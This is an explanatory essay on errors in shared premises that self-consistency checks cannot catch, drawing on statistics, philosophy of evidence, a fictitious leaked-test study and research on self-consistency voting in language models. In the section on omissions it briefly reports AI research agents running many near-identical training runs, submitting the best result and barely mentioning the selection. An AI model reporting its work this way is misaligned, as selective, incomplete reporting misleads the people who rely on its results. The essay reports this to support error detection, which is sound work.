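# Detecting errors in shared premises that self-consistency checks cannot reveal

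## Errors that every part of a work shares

A shared-premise error is a mistake in something that a whole piece of work takes for granted. The tables can add up, the code can run and the abstract can match the results even though the main conclusion is wrong, because every part of the work depends on the same false assumption. Scientists and programmers made such errors long before AI, but the errors matter more now that a single AI system can design an experiment, write the code, run it and draft the paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers of such a report often never see the code or logs behind it. AI systems also do a growing share of the reviewing, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that review by language models reached production scale this year.

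### Terms

An artifact here means the whole work under review, which consists of the text, code, data, results and any record the authors kept of how they made them. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, uses it for the digital objects that accompany a paper and that the authors either created for the study or produced by running it. The wider sense is more useful here because a paper's text also contains assumptions.

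A premise is anything that has to be true for some part of the artifact to be right. Most premises are never written down. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) puts the number of choices in a single study at hundreds or thousands, "many of which are barely conscious or taken for granted", from the size of a flask to the exact wording of an interview question. Few of these choices matter much. A shared premise is one that many parts of the artifact depend on and none of them tests. When a shared premise is false, the artifact contains a shared-premise error.

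A self-consistency check compares the parts of a work, or repeated outputs from its author, only with one another. It can establish precision but not accuracy, a distinction the National Academies illustrate with an archery target. Arrows clustered tightly in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. An archer who cannot see the bull's-eye can judge only how tight the cluster is.

### The usual checks

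The most common self-consistency check is arithmetic. Statcheck, a program that psychologists use, recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey of roughly 250,000 p-values in which statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible. For example, ten people answering in whole numbers cannot average 3.45.

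Newer tools compare words as well as numbers. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, describes a program that mainly verifies citations but also compares the abstract with the body, the text with the tables, the captions with the figures, and statistical results with the sentences that interpret them. Samsonau added these comparisons to catch drift, where somebody edits a number in one place and forgets to change it elsewhere.

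A reviewer with the code can also rerun it, but this tests only whether the result is reproducible. The National Academies call a result reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and replicable if it holds up in newly collected data. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams of researchers re-examined 110 articles from leading journals and could reproduce the published results 85% of the time. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled main treatment variable. Rerunning code with a mislabelled variable gives the same wrong table. Simply Statistics' *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013) makes the general point that reproducibility brings transparency but doesn't guarantee that the analysis is correct.

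An AI author can also be asked to review its own work again, which takes almost no effort but so far has not helped much. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had a model review them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a second review in that session scored 21.7%, and a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which was not significantly better than the single review. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected errors at a higher rate than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

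### The leaked-test example

In a fictitious study, an AI system compares two methods of answering exam questions, an established method A and a new method B, on the same 1,000 test questions. A gets 620 right (62%) and B gets 710 right (71%). The AI system also writes the paper, which concludes that B is better by nine percentage points.

B's training text included 300 of the questions. B answered 276 of those correctly (92%), and 434 of the 700 new questions (62%). All 1,000 questions were new to A, which scored 62% on each group (186 of 300 and 434 of 700). The two methods therefore tie on the 700 questions new to both, and B's whole lead of 90 questions comes from the 300 in its training text.

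The study's files contain both finished methods, the test questions, the answers and the scoring code, but not the text that B learned from. The AI author does not know about the overlap.

The general name for this fault is data leakage. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) notes that leakage does not necessarily cause an explicit error during training. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested AI research systems for it.

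In the usual checks, recomputing the table gives 710 out of 1,000, or 71%, which matches the abstract. If the paper breaks the score down by subject, the rows add up to 710.

The significance test holds up too. The two methods together got 66.5% of their answers right, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The nine-point gap is 4.3 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002 and a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 13.1 points. Because both methods answered the same questions, a paired test, which uses only the questions that exactly one method got right, would be more appropriate. That test gives a p-value below 0.001 however the right answers overlap. These results rule out luck as an explanation for the gap, but memory could still account for it.

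A rerun loads the same B and the same questions and returns 710 again. If B's answers vary slightly between runs, averaging a hundred reruns gives a more precise estimate that is still around 71%, like the arrows in the outer ring. Asking the AI author whether the comparison was fair is no better, because it has the same files and the same mistaken belief, and it wrote the methods section it would consult.

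All four checks pass because every figure they compare depends on the premise that the 1,000 questions were new to both methods. If the files had included B's training text, a simple search would have found 300 of the test questions in it, and the error would have been an ordinary conflict between two files. So whether a mistake counts as a shared-premise error depends partly on what the artifact includes. An author can make a hidden premise checkable by releasing more material.

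### Slips, contradictions, omissions and fraud

Other kinds of error call for other remedies. The table shows how each might look in the leaked-test study.

| Kind of error | In the leaked-test study | Does comparing the parts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip | One table row has 17% where the data give 71% | Usually |
| Contradiction | The methods section calls every question new; an appendix lists 300 of them as training material | Yes, though not which side is wrong |
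| Omission | B lost to A on two other question sets, and the paper leaves them out | Only if a record of those runs survives |
| Fraud | The author invents B's answers, or knows about the 300 questions and hides it | Only if the author was careless |
| Shared-premise error | The author wrongly believes that all 1,000 questions were new | No |

A local slip is an error in one place that little else in the work depends on. *Correction notices in psychology* quotes one notice that attributes the errors to values copied from earlier drafts and missed lines in the statistical output. Such slips are common. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker run on 2,500 published AI papers flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics and formulas.

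A contradiction is a pair of statements in the artifact that cannot both be true. A slip often produces one, but a contradiction can also involve something central to a study, as with the appendix in the table. Contradictions are easy to plant, so tests of AI reviewers use a lot of them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results section. It also reversed conclusions while leaving the supporting statements elsewhere intact. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors such as percentages that add up to more than 100. A reviewer can do well on such items by comparing passages, but this doesn't help on the leaked test, where no passage disagrees with any other.

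Omissions are harder to detect because the missing item is not there to compare. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test on psychology papers, says that a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had measured anything they did not report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. What such a paper does report may be true, whereas in the leaked-test study the headline claim is false even though the author left out nothing it knew.

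Fraud differs from the other kinds in the author's state of mind. The US government's rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but "does not include honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). The definition of a shared-premise error ignores intent. A forger who invents a data set and analyses it flawlessly has given the paper a false shared premise, and a reader who sees only the paper is no better able to detect it than if the error were honest. Consistency tests such as GRIM and statcheck do catch some forgers, but *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) cautions that they were not designed for papers that a language model fabricates entirely, including the tables.

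AI authors may misreport real numbers more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims by hand in papers by AI agents. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five gave a number that was in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who has those files can find such mismatches by tracing each number to its source, and they built a program that does this for about a quarter of claims. They add that a successful trace does not show that the experiment was sound. The 71% in the leaked-test study would pass, since it comes from the run that the paper describes.

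### Hard cases

Suppose a programmer mistypes a physical constant in one line of code, and every later calculation reads it from there. This began as a typing slip, but it counts as a shared-premise error because the definition is based on an error's effect. Many parts of the work depend on the constant, and none tests it. If the paper prints the correct value, comparing the paper with the code will reveal the error.

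Something similar happened in structural biology, when Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used in-house software to work out the shapes of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that a fault in the program switched data and produced a mirror image of the true structure. Chang said of the program's output, "I didn't question it then." The group used the software in five papers between 2001 and 2005 and had to retract them all. Some biochemists had suspected the first structure from the start because biochemical data on related proteins pointed to a different arrangement. One of them, Christopher Higgins, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof in 2006, when they published a sharper structure of a related protein.

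Abram (2026) makes the same distinction for planted errors in physics in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*. An algebra check catches a randomly flipped sign, but it can miss a formula applied outside the range where it holds, because the algebra can be correct even though the physics is wrong.

The unit error that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 was a contradiction between a file and its own specification, which a consistency check can reveal. A ground program wrote thruster data in pound-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface documents required newton-seconds, and the people modelling the trajectory assumed the data were in that unit. The figures were off by a factor of 4.45, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres too low. For the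 next mission, the board recommended auditing transferred data against the specifications. Such an audit would not reveal the error if a sensor reported in pounds while the specification, the code and the paper all treated its readings as newtons. Every absolute value would then be wrong by the same factor, but ratios between readings would still be right, so some of the paper's conclusions would still hold.

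An unsuitable measure is the least clear of the hard cases. Suppose nothing had leaked, and the paper claimed that B *reasons* better than A based on questions that mostly reward recall. Every part of the paper would depend on the premise that the questions measure reasoning, but that premise might be merely debatable rather than false. *Improving open and rigorous science* quotes a definition of error that requires conclusions to be "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect", and many disputes over measurement don't meet that standard. It seems best to call a measure a shared-premise error only where evidence shows that it doesn't measure what the paper claims, and to treat the rest as disagreement. These disagreements can still matter a great deal. When the teams that re-examined the 110 economics and political science articles tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, 72% of the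 significant results stayed significant in the same direction. When they changed how the outcome was measured, only 45% did. The 45% figure comes from just 96 reanalyses, all in economics, and the changes could be as modest as sorting a variable into categories.

A false result from a cited paper counts as a shared error if enough of the new work depends on it. Samsonau's program scores citations in roughly this way, giving a weight of 1.0 to one that supports a specific claim and 0.2 to one that only supplies background. The result can be false even if the source exists and is quoted correctly. Samsonau argues that the evidence behind the cited paper must also hold up, and warns that language models cite retracted papers as readily as any others. His program therefore looks up each reference in Retraction Watch, a database of some 60,000 withdrawn papers. This check helps only after someone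 has discovered the fault, so a biologist who built on Chang's first structure between 2001 and 2006 would have found no retraction.

Chang's own files would not have helped that biologist either, and the files of the leaked-test study would not help a reader who suspects that B had seen the questions. What does a check need from outside a work to expose an error that all its parts share?

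## Why agreement inside a work cannot test what all its parts assume

A check can expose a false premise only if the check would have come out differently had the premise been true. Most checks inside a work fail that condition, for a reason that takes three steps to set out:

1. A result is evidence for an assumption only if the result is more likely when the assumption is true than when it is false.
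2. If the author worked out all of a check's inputs under the assumption, the check passes equally often either way.
3. So a pass leaves the odds on the assumption where they were.

Step 1 comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give it in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

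The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the assumption is true, divided by its probability if the assumption is false. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds that the assumption is true by 20, a ratio of 1/20 divides them by 20, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a reader of the leaked-test study starts with odds of 4 to 1 that all 1,000 questions were new to both methods. The reader recomputes the table, and it adds up. Tables add up when authors copy and add correctly, say 98% of the time. Without the leak, B's score would have been about 620 instead of 710, but the table would have been just as likely to add up. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98 divided by 0.98, or 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Fifty more checks of this kind would also leave them unchanged.

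A search of B's training text, by contrast, can change the odds that the questions are new. Suppose it finds nothing 99% of the time when the questions are new, and only 5% of the time when some have leaked. An empty search then has a likelihood ratio of about 20 and moves the odds to 79 to 1 in favor of the questions being new. A search that finds matches moves them to about 1 to 24.

Passing the significance test counts against the premise. A leak inflates B's score, so a significant lead for B is more likely if there is a leak. If it is three times as likely, passing the test cuts the odds in favor of the premise from 4:1 to 4:3.

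Step 2 is an idealisation, and real ratios may be slightly above 1. Careless authors make more arithmetic slips and probably also let more test questions leak, so a clean table is weak evidence that the author is careful in general. But fifty clean tables mostly repeat the same evidence. And when software fills in the tables, they are clean however carelessly the study was designed.

In section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares such checks to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its story is true. He is discussing a person who tries to remember when a train leaves and checks the memory by picturing the timetable, but the picture comes from the same memory. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle from this passage: "justification consists in appealing to something independent".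 A second copy of the paper could still reveal a smudged word in the first, and self-consistency checks catch local slips in the same way.

### Three reviewers with one premise in common

Adding more people helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same premise. Suppose several reviewers each judge whether a paper's main claim is right, and each is wrong about 10% of papers. The table shows the chance that they are all wrong about the same paper.

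| Number of reviewers | If their errors are independent | If half of each one's errors come from one shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.00% |

In the right-hand column, the shared premise is false for 5% of papers, and every reviewer gets those papers wrong. On the other 95%, each reviewer errs independently at a rate of 5.26%, so each one's overall error rate is still 10%. The chance that all three are wrong is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³, or 5.01%. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce it below 5%.

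The shared premise also makes the reviewers look more reliable than they are. Three independent reviewers return the same verdict on 73% of papers, while three who share the premise agree on 86%. An editor who judged panels by how often their members agreed would therefore prefer the worse one. Approval by three independent reviewers has a likelihood ratio of 729 in favour of the claim (9 × 9 × 9). Approval by three who share the premise has a ratio of only about 16, roughly the same as approval by two of them.

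One reviewer who doesn't rely on the premise helps more than a thousand who do. If that reviewer is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the others, the chance that all four are wrong drops to 0.5%.

The 5% floor is simply the chance that the shared premise is false, so a premise that fails for one paper in a million would do almost no harm. Stegenga and Menon make this point about scientific evidence in general. They doubt that any two lines of evidence ever rest on entirely separate theories, and they see no problem in sharing something as well established as wave optics. The trouble comes from shared assumptions that are themselves open to doubt. (The share of one half is only for illustration. How often AI models make the same mistakes is something to measure.)

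### When a false premise has to clash with something

One objection to step 2 is that false assumptions tend to be exposed when they conflict with something else in the work. This must be true of some of them. If the artifact contains a fact that somebody recorded without using the premise, and the premise rules that fact out, the two contradict each other and a thorough enough comparison will find the contradiction. The leaked test would be such a case if the authors had released B's training text.

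But if the premise is compatible with everything on record, a reviewer will never find a contradiction, because valid reasoning from compatible statements cannot produce one, even if one of them is false. Correct calculations based on the leaked-test files and the belief that the questions were new will all agree with one another.

Philosophers raised the same difficulty against coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls it the alternative systems objection: for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts the first. The files of the leaked-test study are equally consistent with B being nine points better and with B having memorised 300 answers.

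An anomaly fits a premise poorly without contradicting it. Suppose the files also give the year of each question, and the 300 leaked questions happen to be the oldest. A reviewer who sorted the answers by year would see that B did far better on the old questions than on the rest, while A did equally well on both. Nothing in the paper contradicts this, and B might simply be good at old questions. Still, the pattern is much more likely with a leak than without one, so it makes the premise less likely to be true. The information was in the artifact, but the reviewer needed an outside idea (that older questions are more likely to have leaked) to know where to look. The paper's own breakdown by subject would not have revealed the leak if the leaked questions were spread evenly across subjects.

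### Agreeing witnesses

Agreement between separate reports can be very strong evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, because liars would be unlikely to invent the same lie.

Roche describes such a case in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. There are ten suspects, the witnesses are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers, and each independently names Smith. If the suspects start out equally likely to be guilty and a liar picks an innocent name at random, each report has a likelihood ratio of 9. One witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, two raise it to 90%, and three raise it to nearly 99%. If two of the three witnesses merely repeat the name the other gave, the probability stays at 50%.

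Philosophers have since argued over how little credibility the witnesses need to begin with. Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that they need none, provided they are independent. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. In terms of odds, the proof is that if the reports are independent once the truth of the matter is fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply. A report that is worthless by itself has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports have a combined ratio of 1. Coherence can therefore add support only when the individual reports already provide some.

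Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, even when the reports are independent and individually credible. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so a fixed measure of coherence must rank some pairs wrongly. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005.

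Some philosophers dispute this lesson. Huemer now thinks that the usual definition of independence is the wrong one, and Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems have limited epistemic reach. Staffan Angere's computer simulations, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that greater coherence usually does go with greater probability. But internal agreement still cannot test a shared premise. Even BonJour, who gave coherence the most credit, required independent witnesses. The tables, text and rerun of a single study are not independent witnesses to its premise, because they all take the premise from the same author and none of them reports on whether it is true.

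A clash between beliefs is often a good reason to revise one of them, so a failed consistency check can be very informative even where a pass means little.

### Agreeing instruments

Results from different instruments can depend on the same premise without anyone noticing. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. Fitz-James reported seeing it with electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved with several different chemicals, and even in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species, and work on their function continued into the 1970s. According to Stegenga and Menon, the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists came to think that mesosomes were a by-product of preparation. New ways of preserving bacteria helped change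 their minds.

A doubtful shared premise can also turn out to be true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that turned harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and the effects of enzymes that break down DNA or protein. Critics replied that all six depended on one method of purification, and that the available tests could miss up to 5% protein. This weakness was real, but Avery's group was right about DNA.

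Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder to show that even instruments with nothing in common can mislead when their results are combined. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait, so each clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 33%. Hair and blood tests are unrelated techniques, but the two traits are linked among the suspects, so multiplying the likelihood ratios would give the wrong answer.

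### Agreeing models

The ecologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for trusting results that hold across many models. In 1966 he recommended treating one problem with several models that simplify in different ways, because all models contain false simplifications. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from any particular simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Margherita Harris. In the same passage, he wrote that the models should have "a common biological assumption".

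Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued against Levins that if every model is false, a conclusion they all imply can be false too. The models' agreement establishes the conclusion only if one of them is known to be true.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) split each model into a common core C and a variable part V. If C implies the result R when combined with V₁, with V₂ and with every other admissible V, then C implies R regardless of V. Agreement among the models therefore shows that R depends on the core. It supports the truth of R only "if we also have confidence that the constant part is true", and Levins relied on observation for that confidence. He and his critics therefore hold similar views on shared premises.

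Vito Volterra's predator-prey model is a much-studied example. It implied that a poison that kills predators and prey in equal proportion will leave more prey and fewer predators. The original model assumed that prey could not hide. Later modellers dropped that assumption and got the same result, which increased their confidence that the result comes from the model's core assumptions, that predators gain from abundant prey and prey lose from abundant predators. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, calls this non-empirical confirmation, because the modellers learned what follows from the core but made no new observations of fish. In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the criticism, arguing that discovering a logical consequence gives no new evidence. Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know every consequence of their assumptions in advance, so they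 learn something by discovering one, though they still need evidence about the core to link it to the world.

In the leaked-test study, a reviewer could mark the answers more strictly, drop one subject at a time or switch to another statistical test, and B would probably win every time. This would rule out the marking scheme and the choice of subjects as sources of the lead. The questions could still be the source, because every version of the analysis uses them. Varying the analysis is therefore useful for ruling out some explanations, but twenty agreeing versions should not be counted as twenty pieces of evidence that the questions were new.

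### What a failed check leaves open

Even when a check conflicts with a shared premise, the conflict doesn't show that the premise is what's wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about experiments in the early twentieth century. A prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, so when it fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to find the problem the way a watchmaker can take apart a watch.

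One of his examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light, which vibrates in a single direction. Franz Neumann had proposed a particular direction of vibration, from which Wiener predicted a pattern of light and dark bands. When the bands did not appear, Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But the prediction also assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal could still be correct if brightness depended on potential energy instead.

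Duhem thought that no rule of logic settles such cases and that physicists have to rely on "good sense". Good sense usually does settle them eventually. Jean-Baptiste Biot had long defended the particle theory of light, but he gave it up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, even though Biot could still have blamed some other assumption. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, warns against taking Duhem's point to show more than that logic alone doesn't settle such cases. It may be unreasonable to save a hypothesis even when someone could do so without contradiction.

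The reviewer who finds that B does far better on old questions faces Duhem's problem on a small scale. B may have seen the questions, it may really be better at the older style, or the scoring code may mark answers to old questions wrongly in B's favour. Marking the 300 answers by hand would test the scoring code but not the other two explanations.

In such disputes, people tend to blame the assumptions they already doubted, so they are less likely to blame the premises they share. Duhem observed that the physicists of any period accept some assumptions without test and adjust the others when an experiment contradicts their predictions. For thousands of years, one of the untested assumptions was that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium. Carpenters checked a plank by looking along it, and surveyors lined up their sights, so the usual test of straightness depended on this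 assumption. When Francesco Grimaldi observed diffraction, the slight spreading of light around the edge of an obstacle, physicists at first attributed it to some source of error. Optics progressed rapidly once they gave up the assumption that light travels in straight lines.

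## What repeated answers from one model can and cannot show

An AI model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. In a self-consistency check, a user asks the question many times and sees whether the answers agree. The check needs no answer key, and developers use it to choose an answer and to decide how much to trust that answer.

### Voting over many samples

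Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, solved 56.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset with a single answer and 74.4% with the most common of 40.

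Voting relies on wrong answers differing from one another. Wang and colleagues supposed that faulty solutions are "less likely to arrive at the *same* answer" than sound ones. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of samples and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers, a single sample is usually wrong. But each wrong answer appears in only 10% of samples, so a vote over 40 samples will almost always pick the right one.

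Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 55% of samples and the right answer in the other 45%. A majority vote is then right about 26% of the time with 41 samples and about 2% of the time with 401, because more samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

Voting often lowers the chance of a right answer on questions that are hard for the model. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, both small models. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that gained from voting gained more than the others lost. A small rise in the average can therefore hide harm on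 many questions. The percentages would be different for stronger models, which get more of these questions right.

### Errors that never vary

If wrong answers scatter, the amount of scatter should also warn of an error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question (they used ten).
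2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69. In one published example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. High entropy marks the answer as doubtful.

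Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors and warn that it doesn't help with systematic ones, such as a common misconception the model learned in training.

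In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well errors can be detected when a model repeats them. They compared the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word with 15 random samples. They called the answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

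Much of that fall follows from the definition. Errors selected for not varying have almost no entropy, while some correct answers do vary, so the detector ranks those correct answers as the more doubtful ones. It is more worrying that detectors of other kinds got worse too:

| Detector (Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ) | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
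| Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The probe is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Even with this probe, self-consistent errors were harder to tell from correct answers.

Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between repeated answers were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Comparing repeated answers can therefore reveal a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

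Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model. They ran Llama's answers through Qwen2.5-14B, trained another probe on Qwen's internal activity and combined the two probes' scores. On the self-consistent errors in the table, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When both probes were trained on trivia questions instead of SciQ, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. They had noticed that self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, though other pairs of models may share more. The method also depends on outside information, because the probes need training examples that somebody has already marked right or wrong.

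Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training, but they did not test either explanation.

### How reasoning affects repeated errors

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with older models can't show the effect of the reasoning alone, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by testing Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The tests used two sizes of Qwen3 and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question. The study also included four other models for comparison, for a total of 74,944 samples.

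He measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that gave a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 20, and eight samples give 20 twice, 12 four times, and 15 and 18 once each. Six samples are wrong, so C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and a vote returns 12. If the six wrong answers had all been different, C would have been 0 and the right answer would have won with two votes. If all six had been 12, C would have been 1.

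Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five question sets). It rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond. Four of the ten increases are small or uncertain enough to be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all ten differences are in the same direction. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the remaining errors came from harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions the model got wrong at least twice with either setting. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

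But reasoning also reduced the number of problems where the spread of wrong answers could decide a vote. The spread can do so only if fewer than about half the samples are right, and reasoning cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. (Both figures include problems with no right samples, which voting cannot solve.) The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that did not.

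Agreement also still ranked answers well. Its AUROC for Qwen3 was between 0.87 and 0.96 without reasoning and between 0.81 and 0.94 with it. A user of a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors overall, but slightly less warning from disagreement when one occurs. Althoubi tried giving more weight to the samples in which the model was more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set significantly beat a plain vote.

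### Rewording the question

A stricter test changes the wording of the question as well as the random draw. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, did this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Despite the title, the models answered finance questions and did not judge anything. The questions came from three professional exams and a set of calculations on company accounts, with 200 from each. The variations were of ten kinds, including reordering the options, translating the question and adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each kind. Each model's answers to the original and its three versions received a consistency score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent. The 23,170 observations fell out as follows:

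| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Of the 2,014 errors, 60% were consistent and would pass through a filter that kept only consistent answers. The filter would reduce the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

These counts give likelihood ratios like those in the previous section. Consistency appeared in 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.5, so a consistent answer raises the odds of being right by only about half. Inconsistency appeared in 7% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so it cuts those odds by a factor of about 5. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a right answer.

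Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer in every version, and that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 removed hardly any of them. Both results are partly due to the scoring. On a multiple-choice question, one different answer out of four lowers the score to 0.59, so only unanimous answers can meet either threshold. The number of identical errors, 942, is also the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice exams. The 60% figure doesn't depend on this, but it comes from only 800 underlying questions, all about finance.

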